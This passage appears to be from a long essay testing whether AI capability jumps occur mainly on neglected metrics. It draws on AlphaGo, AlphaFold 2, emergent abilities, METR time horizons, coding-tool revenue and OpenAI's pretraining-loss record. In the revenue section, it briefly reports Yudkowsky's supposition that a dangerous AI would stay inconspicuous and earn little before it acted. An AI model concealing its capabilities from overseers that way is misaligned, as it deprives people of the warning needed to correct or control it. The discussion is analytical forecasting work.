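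Christiano's estimate of how far the jump was ahead of schedule grew over time. In his first discussion with Yudkowsky, he said it was worth a few years. Later he calculated about six years, measuring skill in the handicap stones that weaker players receive. After Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious metric, Christiano used Elo points and found that AlphaGo Zero was about 11 years ahead of a trend starting from programs of 2012. He then subtracted at least two years for more powerful hardware and something for inflated ratings, since programs that play against versions of themselves tend to look stronger than they are. His final best guess was probably ten years, which he agreed was a lot bigger than five.

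An earlier forecast leads to a similar answer. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs might beat the human world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same pace. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later, about eight years early. So the jump was real, but at around ten years it is only just large enough for AI Impacts to record.

Christiano's explanation, that a large laboratory had replaced lone programmers, could have been given beforehand. It was public knowledge before 2015 that Zen, one of the strongest programs, was mostly one person's work and that few people would pay for a Go program. Yudkowsky describes DeepMind's effort as a team of about 15 people using Google's specialized chips. No one else had tried on that scale. Facebook was also developing a Go program at the time, but with a team of two, and its program only reached the level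 of a strong amateur.

The explanation works less well as a forecast. Christiano said that predicting the jump would require knowing how progress in Go depends on research spending, and admitted that he was partly explaining the result after the fact. A forecaster would also have needed to know that DeepMind would take an interest in Go.

Performance relative to cost probably jumped too. By 2018, volunteers had used DeepMind's published methods to build Leela Zero, a free program that could beat professionals while running on a home computer. But hardly anyone had been spending money to make Go programs cheaper or stronger before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo supports the claim that jumps happen on neglected measures.

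### AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists have tried for decades to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Since 1994, research groups have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, where they predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and the organizers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

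CASP's hardest category contains proteins that resemble no known structure. The best group's median score there stayed around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. At CASP13 in 2018, DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored 58.9, ahead of 52.5 for the next group. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 in this category and 92.4 across all proteins. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about a third of the next group's.

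The size of this jump depends heavily on which earlier trend we compare it with. If the trend starts from a score of 40 in 2016, the best score rose by about 9.5 points a year up to 2018. At that rate, the next 28 points would have taken about three years instead of two, so AlphaFold 2 was only about one year ahead. If the trend starts from 40 in 2006, the best score rose by about 1.6 points a year, and AlphaFold 2 was about 16 years ahead. The longer trend seems fairer, because DeepMind itself produced the steep rise in 2018. A trend that ends before DeepMind entered would be almost flat and make the jump larger still. All these figures are approximate, because the proteins differ from contest to contest.

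People were clearly trying to improve this metric, since the contest existed for that purpose. About 100 groups took part in 2018. If each had five people working on the problem, at $100,000 a year each, the field was spending around $50 million a year. That is small by drug industry standards but far more than anyone had spent on computer Go. Christiano said in 2021 that he didn't know how big the community was or what AlphaFold 2 was good for, and guessed that its value was pretty small.

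The arrival of a rich laboratory partly explains the progress, but it fits the 2018 contest better than the 2020 one, because DeepMind first entered in 2018. Its lead that year was modest. If a new budget had used up the easy gains, progress should have slowed afterward, yet the best score rose by about 19 points in 2018 and by 28 in 2020. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on hardware that it compared to 100 to 200 graphics processors, which a well-funded university could have rented. In July 2021, after DeepMind had outlined its approach in public, David Baker's group at the University of Washington released RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. This suggests that knowing what to build mattered more than having the money.

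Yudkowsky's explanation is that only DeepMind knew how to combine many ideas that existed separately elsewhere in AI research, and that it shocked the field again after the first AlphaFold. This explanation fits the record better. A defender of the claim could have predicted in 2017 that a large laboratory would do well at protein folding, but would have found it much harder to predict in 2019 that the same laboratory's second attempt would be the bigger surprise.

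Usable protein structures also suddenly became much easier to get. Measuring one in a laboratory can take months or years, and researchers had published fewer than 200,000 in half a century. By July 2022, DeepMind and its partners had released predictions for over 200 million proteins, though many are only partly reliable. Yudkowsky himself said in 2021 that AlphaFold 2 had not yet had much impact on the real world, so AlphaFold 2 does not show that a technology's economic value can jump in the same way.

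High-temperature superconductors are similar, because physicists had sought warmer superconductors for decades before the record jumped in 1987.

### Which cases count against the claim

The Atlantic telegraph, the 1919 flight, the intercontinental missile and AlphaFold 2 all produced jumps on metrics that many people were already paying to improve. Defenders of the hypothesis can discount the flight because travelers wanted cheap, comfortable crossings as well as fast ones. That reply is fair, and someone could have given it in 1918. It works less well for the missile, since speed was a large part of what air forces were buying, and it fails for AlphaFold 2, because accuracy was the field's goal and the cost of achieving it fell as well.

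Nuclear weapons count against the claim if the metric is explosive energy per unit of weight, which armies were paying to improve, but not if it is explosive energy per dollar in 1945. Defenders of the claim can reasonably prefer a metric that includes cost, provided they apply the same standard to other technologies. That would rule out some of the smooth trends they often cite, such as chess ratings, which also leave out cost.

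| Case | Already an aim? | Earlier spending | Did spending jump? | Did a measure including cost jump? | Counts against the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* | No, size was a means | Little on size itself | Yes, on one ship | No | No |
| Atlantic telegraph | Yes | Substantial, on mail ships | Yes | Perhaps, for urgent messages | Yes |
| 1919 Atlantic flight | Yes | Heavy, on liners | Yes, on wartime aircraft | No | Yes, on speed alone |
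| George Washington Bridge | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Unknown | Unclear |
| Nuclear weapons | Partly | Substantial, on chemical explosives | Yes, enormously | Not at first | On energy per weight |
| Intercontinental missile | Yes | Very heavy, on bombers | Yes, on rockets | Unknown | Yes |
| Wright brothers | Yes, for enthusiasts | Small | No | No | No |
| Bitcoin | Yes, for enthusiasts | Very small | No | No | No |
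| AlphaGo | Yes, for a few programmers | Very small | Yes | Probably | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Moderate, by about 100 groups | Somewhat, mostly before 2018 | Yes, per usable structure | Yes, most clearly |

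## Smooth loss and sudden abilities in trained models

We know exactly what a language model's developers are trying to improve, because they write the target into the training program. For most inventions, we can only infer this from budgets and contests. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes large amounts of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error on that token is −log *p*. The average error over a large sample of text is the *pretraining loss*. Gradient descent directly reduces this loss, and developers spend heavily on computing power for the same purpose, so it counts as an optimized metric.

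Most of a language model's specific abilities are by-products of training it to predict text. Nobody designed GPT-3's pretraining to teach addition, for example, but the text contained some sums, and a model that can add predicts them better. Sums are such a small part of the text that a model could master them with hardly any effect on its average loss. If jumps occur mainly on measures nobody was optimizing, the loss should fall smoothly while abilities like addition sometimes appear suddenly.

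### A smooth cause with an abrupt effect

Pretraining loss follows *scaling laws*, formulas that relate it to the size of the model, the amount of text or the amount of computation. In a typical one, loss falls as a power of compute, the total number of calculations in training:

loss = *a* × compute^(−*b*).

If *b* is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is an 11% cut whether the model is small or huge. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Each curve describes one way of building models, and a better method can change *a* or *b*.

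Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability 0.80, it completes the task about 1% of the time (0.80²⁰). At 0.90 per step it completes the task 12% of the time, and at 0.98 it does so 67% of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps therefore takes the model from almost always failing the task to usually completing it.

If developers released these three models a year apart, the last improvement in percentage points would equal five years of progress at the previous year's pace. That is a discontinuity of four years, too small for AI Impacts to record. Measured as a multiple, progress slowed, because the success rate rose about tenfold in the first year and 5.5-fold in the second. A tool can therefore become usable quite suddenly without a large discontinuity in the historical sense.

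### The argument over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called abilities *emergent* if they appear in large models but not in small ones. They gathered published results for five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and plotted the scores against training compute. In their examples, scores stay near chance over a wide range of compute and then rise well above it. GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but four- and five-digit numbers only at 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

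Part of the abruptness comes from large gaps in size between the models tested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracy at three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The first rise, of 7 percentage points, took about one doubling in size, while the second, of 72 points, took almost four. Accuracy therefore rose by about 6 points per doubling and then by about 19, which is a threefold increase in the rate rather than the tenfold difference between the two rises.

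In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. In their simple model, an answer counts as correct only if all *k* of its tokens are correct, so

accuracy ≈ e^(−*k* × loss per token).

For a five-token answer, halving the loss from 1 to 0.5 raises accuracy from 0.7% to 8%. Two further halvings raise it to 29% and then 54%.

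"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps depend on how answers are scored. Four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, were asked to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the whole answer had to be right, accuracy on long answers jumped at the largest size. Counting the wrong tokens in the same answers showed steady improvement instead. Asking more questions also revealed that the small models were occasionally right, which a short test would have missed.

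"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests with 39 scoring rules. Over 92% of the abilities on an earlier list of emergent abilities appeared under two of those rules. One requires an exact match with the correct text. The other gives full marks if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise. The percentage would be weaker evidence that the scoring rules produce the jumps if most of the tests used those two rules anyway.

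Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. In the paper, he and his two co-authors were more cautious and accepted that language models may have other abilities that really emerge.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the correct answers rose even while their scores stayed flat. But they thought that a lack of partial credit could explain only some of the jumps, and that it did not help predict when a score would rise sharply.

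Berti and colleagues object that a smooth score can measure the wrong thing. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also think Schaeffer's group set too strict a threshold in part of the BIG-Bench analysis. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at four successive model sizes would fall far short of that threshold.

Their survey describes later evidence on both sides. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and scored them partly by the probability they gave to the correct option. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, even these graded scores stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then climbed. Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks among 5,755 models from a public leaderboard, but pooling models from many developers can hide sudden changes that happen at a different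 size in each family. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that mixing easy and hard questions can have the opposite effect and create an apparent threshold.

### When only the finished task counts

A graded score helps forecasters because it shows progress while the success rate is still close to zero. But it doesn't remove the jump for someone who needs the whole task done. An accountant can't use a total with four of its five digits right, and anyone who needs all 20 steps sees success rise from 1% to 67%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the best metric may depend on what people want.

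How abruptly a model becomes useful also depends on how people use it. This table assumes that mistakes are independent of one another.

| Accuracy per step | Success in one unsupervised attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | Average number of steps a supervisor must correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 69% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | Over 99.9% | 2 |
| 0.98 | 67% | Over 99.9% | 0.4 |

When a supervisor checks every step, the weakest model already completes most of the work, and later models improve on it steadily, much as Christiano would expect. A user who can recognize a success does slightly better with 100 attempts by the weakest model than with one attempt by the strongest. This approach is realistic for a short program that either passes its tests or fails them, but much less realistic when one failure does damage or raises an alarm, as in breaking into a computer network.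 Jumps in usefulness should therefore be largest on long tasks that nobody can check or repeat.

### How well loss predicts abilities

A jump would be less surprising if people could use the loss to predict when it was coming. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked published results for 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved along a smooth curve that researchers could extrapolate. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or took off suddenly. Since a sudden takeoff is only one of these five patterns, the study is better evidence of unpredictability than of jumps. The pattern could also depend on experimental details. On one common-sense test, scores changed direction in one set of experiments and followed a smooth curve in another.

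Other recent work is more encouraging about predicting benchmark accuracy. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found a simple power law that links accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly to the training budget, without using the loss. It worked for models with up to 17 billion parameters, as long as the ratio of text to model size stayed fixed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes using task-specific measurements from early in training to forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute.

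*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of every size fall on a single curve of ability against loss. But for tests that small models nearly always fail, including school mathematics and programming, it measures ability as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. That curve could stay smooth even if the number of correct answers jumped.

Forecasters can sometimes predict an ability better by looking inside a network for the parts that the ability needs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) applies this approach to small models but lists obstacles to using it on the largest ones. Researchers have not identified such parts for most of the abilities that worry them, and leading developers train only one model at full size, so they have no other model of that size to compare it with.

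### Luck in training

Even two models of the same size can differ, because developers start each network from random numbers and show it the text in a random order. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that usually succeeded and a group that usually failed. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size.

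The two groups remained distinct under a graded score, so the scoring rule did not create them. Zhao and colleagues also reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter language model 80 times and trained each resulting version further. The versions' MMLU scores also split into groups, while their training losses formed a single smooth cluster. This is close to what the claim about neglected metrics predicts, though the ability was modest. The better group had learned to answer in the required format, which was enough to score at least the 25% expected from guessing.

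*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends this finding to when abilities appear during training. In that study, abilities appeared suddenly and at random times, when the network learned which earlier parts of the text to use for a task.

Competition among developers would not smooth out a jump of this kind. If each model has a 10% chance of acquiring an ability in training and otherwise lacks it completely, a single developer will probably miss it, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten developers will succeed. As models grow and the odds improve, the average score of the ten will rise gradually. Users can choose the best model, though, and the best score will still leap from low to high, although sooner than it would have with one developer.

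### Sudden success under reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. Developers are then optimizing for the ability itself, which was a by-product of pretraining.

Progress can still be abrupt. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models from two families learned almost nothing for a long time and then improved very quickly. This happened on artificial programming puzzles and on a task that required code to simulate bouncing balls.

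In the 20-step example, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If only a complete solution earns a reward, training has almost nothing to reinforce. At 80% per step, the model succeeds about once in 87 attempts, and each success makes others more likely. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically for a mixture of shorter and longer tasks. Rewards on each longer task stay near zero for a long time, then rise rapidly once successes are frequent enough to learn from.

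These results fit the claim poorly, because the score that jumps is the one that training is designed to raise. They also suggest a different reason why pretraining loss falls smoothly. In the 2021 discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, the writer Gwern Branwen attributed the smoothness to averaging over hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs. A sudden improvement at arithmetic disappears in an average that also covers recipes, court judgments and many other kinds of text. Reinforcement learning on a single task has an equally clear target but doesn't average over so many skills. Whether a metric improves smoothly may therefore depend more on how many skills it covers than on how hard people try to improve it.

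The experiments show that such jumps happen, but not how often. Developers can reduce these jumps by rewarding partial progress or starting with easier tasks. They have good reason to do so, because training for a long period without rewards wastes computing power.

### From one training run to the best available system

A model can improve suddenly during training without being much better than the best existing system. If a new model's score on some task rises from 0% to 80% in one day of training, but last year's best model already scored 75%, the best available score has risen by only 5 points. Grace drew this distinction in a reply reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. She cares about one system doing much better than the previous one, and sees no reason why a jump within training would matter if it doesn't lead to that.

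Soares agreed that leaps within training are not the main issue. He expects people to build new systems in new ways, and he expects some of those systems to learn much faster than their predecessors. One might surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon, shortly after it starts working. Even if its learning curve were smooth from minute to minute, the capability of the best available system would still have jumped.

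Graphs of ability against model size need the same caution, because the horizontal axis is not time. Suppose an ability rises from almost nothing to 80% over a tenfold increase in compute. If the leading models' compute grows fourfold a year, the rise will take about 20 months, and a developer that releases a model every few months will reveal the stages in between. If a developer makes the whole tenfold increase between one release and the next, people will see a sudden jump.

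The size at which an ability appears can also change. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than random guessing, but LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. They suggest that better training data may be one reason.

### What was discontinuous about GPT-3

GPT-3 was a large step of this kind, with about ten times as many parameters as any comparable model before it. One participant in the 2021 discussion had plotted the *perplexity* of language models over time on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity is calculated from the loss and falls with it. GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend.

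Gwern replied that perplexity had nothing to do with GPT-3's impact. The model could take on new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted the model size at which this would begin. Gwern added that nobody could say at what perplexity a model would be able to hack computers or support a multi-billion-dollar company. Yudkowsky agreed. He said that people who find a smooth trend underneath such jumps, and then predict smooth progress in what AI can do, are playing something like a shell game.

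Christiano said he was happy to also predict benchmark scores and revenue, and that people usually extrapolate performance on tasks they care about. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. The participant who had plotted perplexity found it suspicious that the things said to jump were also the hardest to measure. The participant added that in a Google study of chatbots, human ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were had improved closely in line with perplexity.

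Another participant pointed out that arithmetic is easy to measure, and that although its curve may be continuous, GPT-3 got halfway up it with a single increase in size. Somebody else suggested revenue as a measure, since it might have been zero for models of this type until GPT-3, and complained that the straight lines were "in the wrong variables". The reply was that every new product goes from no revenue to some, and that revenue would probably grow continuously after that.

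GPT-3 fell well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on perplexity. Its arithmetic improved abruptly with model size, but pocket calculators were still better at adding numbers. No existing tool could substitute for its ability to pick up a new task from a few examples, but few people had measured that ability in language models before 2020, so there is no good earlier trend for calculating how many years ahead GPT-3 was.

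## AI measures that companies compete on, including revenue

Few people had measured what GPT-3 did best, but AI companies now compete on how well their models write code and solve hard problems, and on revenue. If heavy effort makes progress smooth, these measures should improve smoothly. Some of the figures are public, and Christiano and Yudkowsky made forecasts about such measures in 2021, before anyone knew which would jump.

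### Forecasts from 2021

In 2021, soon after OpenAI released Codex, a model that wrote computer code (the name now refers to a more independent coding agent), Christiano guessed that its value would climb quickly to some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky gave no such forecast. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. But if he had to bet on a product's revenue jumping sharply, he would choose one in a lightly regulated business such as coding.

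GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, originally ran on Codex. Microsoft reported 4.7 million paying subscribers in January 2026, 75% more than a year before. At the basic price of $10 a month, they would pay about $560 million a year. If Christiano's path starts at $10 million at the end of 2021, it reaches about $180 million by early 2026. By this estimate, Copilot's revenue grew about 2.6-fold a year, fairly close to Christiano's offhand guess of twofold.

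Newer products grew much faster. Cursor is a code editor from the start-up Anysphere, and Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that can work through a programming task by itself. The table gives annualized sales from company statements and press reports, except that Copilot's sales are estimated using its basic price.

| Product | January 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion |
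| Cursor | $0.1 billion | $2 billion |
| Claude Code | Not yet released | $2.5 billion |
| Total | $0.4 billion | $5.1 billion |

The total rose about twelvefold in a year, or about eightfold if every Copilot subscriber paid the business price of $19. The total also leaves out the new Codex, which OpenAI sells mainly as part of its ChatGPT subscriptions. Christiano's path would have reached $5 billion around the end of 2030, so it was nearly five years too slow as a forecast for coding tools in general.

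The shape of the curve supports Yudkowsky more. On the same assumptions, sales of these tools had been growing a little under threefold a year since late 2023. A twelvefold rise in one year equals about two and a half years of growth at that rate, a discontinuity of a year and a half. Yudkowsky correctly identified an industry where income would surge, but the surge was more a change in growth rate than a jump.

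Christiano also expected the value of machine translation to grow closer to twofold than tenfold a year. That forecast is hard to check because people now get much of their translation from general chatbots and free services whose providers don't report its value separately.

The clearest test of Yudkowsky's and Christiano's judgment came from mathematics. Both estimated the probability that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put it above 16% and Christiano below 8%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. Christiano also put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. He defined that in advance as problem 6, or problem 3 for certain combinations of topics.

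On the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, but took up to three days on a single problem. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score of 35 on that year's problems within the time limits, but neither solved problem 6. Although DeepMind's systems had solved problem 6 in 2024, the problem that counted under Christiano's rule that year was problem 3, which they did not solve.

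Yudkowsky thought a gold medal was at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so the result should at least double the odds we give to his view of AI progress relative to Christiano's. It is weaker evidence about whether progress is smooth, because the forecast was about how soon an AI would succeed, and the best score rose by only seven points in the final year. There was no good record of AI scores on whole Olympiad papers before 2024, so there is no earlier trend to compare with the later scores to measure a jump.

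### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies usually report an annualized *run rate*, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is higher than its revenue over the past year. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of ten each year, the run rate is about 2.6 times the revenue of the previous twelve months. OpenAI ended 2025 with a run rate above $20 billion, but its revenue for the year was about $13 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024.

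| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion | $29 billion |
| About the start of April 2026 | $24 billion | $30 billion | $54 billion |

These figures are rounded, and the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, so the totals are approximate. Combined revenue grew 3.3-fold in 2024 and 4.1-fold in 2025, then 1.9-fold in about three months. At the 2025 pace, the last rise would have taken a little over five months, so revenue was about two months ahead of trend. Anthropic's revenue alone was about three months ahead of its trend of roughly tenfold growth a year.

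The growth rate of revenue has therefore changed, but revenue has shown nothing close to a ten-year discontinuity. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) likewise attributes an acceleration in frontier AI revenue to Anthropic, but suggests that Anthropic's growth might slow to the field's pace now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

This supports the claim less than it seems to because, as with artificial light, when a trend is steep it is almost impossible to jump many years ahead of it. Anthropic would have had to multiply its revenue by ten billion to get ten years ahead of tenfold yearly growth. In absolute terms, though, the company added about $21 billion to its run rate in about three months, after taking three years to reach the first $9 billion.

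The record fits a more specific prediction by Christiano, who argued that if AI could end the world out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere. So far, no such product has appeared that way. Anthropic's revenue rose from $100 million to $1 billion in one year and to $9 billion in the next, so people could have foreseen that it might then reach tens of billions. But Yudkowsky never accepted this test, because he expected regulation and slow adoption to keep a dangerous AI from earning much before it acted.

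### Time horizons

The evaluation group METR tracks an ability closer to what developers are trying to build. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Developers spend heavily on making models complete long programming tasks, so the time horizon is a good example of an optimized metric, although developers do not train for this exact number.

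The time horizon has grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. The first three doubling times below come from ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the last comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
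| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| First part of 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

No single release in this record was years ahead of trend. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted that progress had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps. By then, developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Either could plausibly have caused a jump, and an eight-hour time horizon by that date had seemed possible beforehand.

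The largest single step came a few months later. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that its successor, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. At the historical rate, that rise would have taken almost nine months, so the newer model was about six months ahead of trend. METR was very unsure of the newer model's horizon and gave a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would have been only about two years ahead. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a model that could complete tasks that take one person more than 400 years of full-time work.

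In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. METR's later figure of 27 hours suggests the original forecast was quite good, though it comes from different tasks. A forecaster who treated the twelve-hour estimate as the start of a steeper trend could easily have overshot.

Measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people may understate the recent acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range before 2025, so the earlier trend overstates how fast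 their ability was rising.

The doubling time looks fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less reliable, and a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them. One untested problem is that METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks appear shorter than they are and could distort the growth rate too.

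Progress has been slower where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR did rate the newest models as borderline acceptable at the task, up from clearly unacceptable a year earlier. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can mark the answer, so developers have put most of their effort into tasks that can be marked this way. In this case, progress sped up on the optimized abilities and lagged on the less optimized ones, so a neglected measure can just as well stay flat as jump.

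### The acceleration in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is the most directly optimized metric in AI, and its smooth decline was the best evidence that underlying progress is steady. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposed that developers use the measure to agree on common limits, which they would not pass until they could better understand and monitor their models.

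*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code that OpenAI had held back from training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous three years. Ordinary scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

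This is a sharp change in growth rate. Nine months of progress at the new rate would have taken more than five years at the old one. If OpenAI had published nothing between February and November, outsiders would have seen a discontinuity of about four and a half years, still below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But several models came out during those months, each with a lower loss.

The exact ratio is open to doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement, and calls this possible but unlikely. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the record doesn't correct for the change, the early progress looks smaller and the later acceleration larger. The test text also consists entirely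 of OpenAI's code, so a model could improve faster on it than on other text simply because its training included more code.

Some of the apparent acceleration may also be catching up, which AI Impacts does not count as a discontinuity. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It succeeded in March 2026 with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, later models then used computing power that had become available in the meantime.

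If gw is right, OpenAI kept trying to improve pretraining while it worked on reinforcement learning, but the improvements all depended on a successful large training run, so they arrived together when the run finally worked. In that case, a defender of the claim could not explain the jump by saying that OpenAI had neglected pretraining.

The acceleration does not refute version (a) of the claim, which says that jumps are rarer on optimized metrics, because it was not a jump. Christiano's view has always allowed for sharp changes of pace. The acceleration is a bigger problem for the claim's practical use. Someone who extrapolated OpenAI's loss at the end of 2025 would have expected a fall of about 0.02 over the following year and would have been off by a factor of several, on the metric where effort was greatest and most direct. Smoothness is useful to forecasters mainly because it lets them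 predict, and they cannot predict very far ahead if a trend can become seven times steeper within a few months.

People outside a company get no warning from a curve that only the company can see, even if the curve is perfectly smooth. OpenAI did not publish its record until about nine months after the acceleration began.

### Gains that do not appear in the loss

Loss can also stay flat while models become much more capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's proposal in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning. His best evidence, reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, comes from OpenAI's own models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

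| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are *reasoning models*, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. They scored far above GPT-4o, which had almost the same loss, and above GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

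Other models show a similar gap. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied open-weight reasoning models. Among those with the same pretraining loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best such models overall. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He had made the same complaint about GPT-3, and it is now better supported because two models with the same loss can differ so much in capability.

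The capability index is a fairer test of usefulness, since companies compete on many of the benchmarks in it. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In a related analysis, it found a clear acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Reasoning models appeared to bring both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

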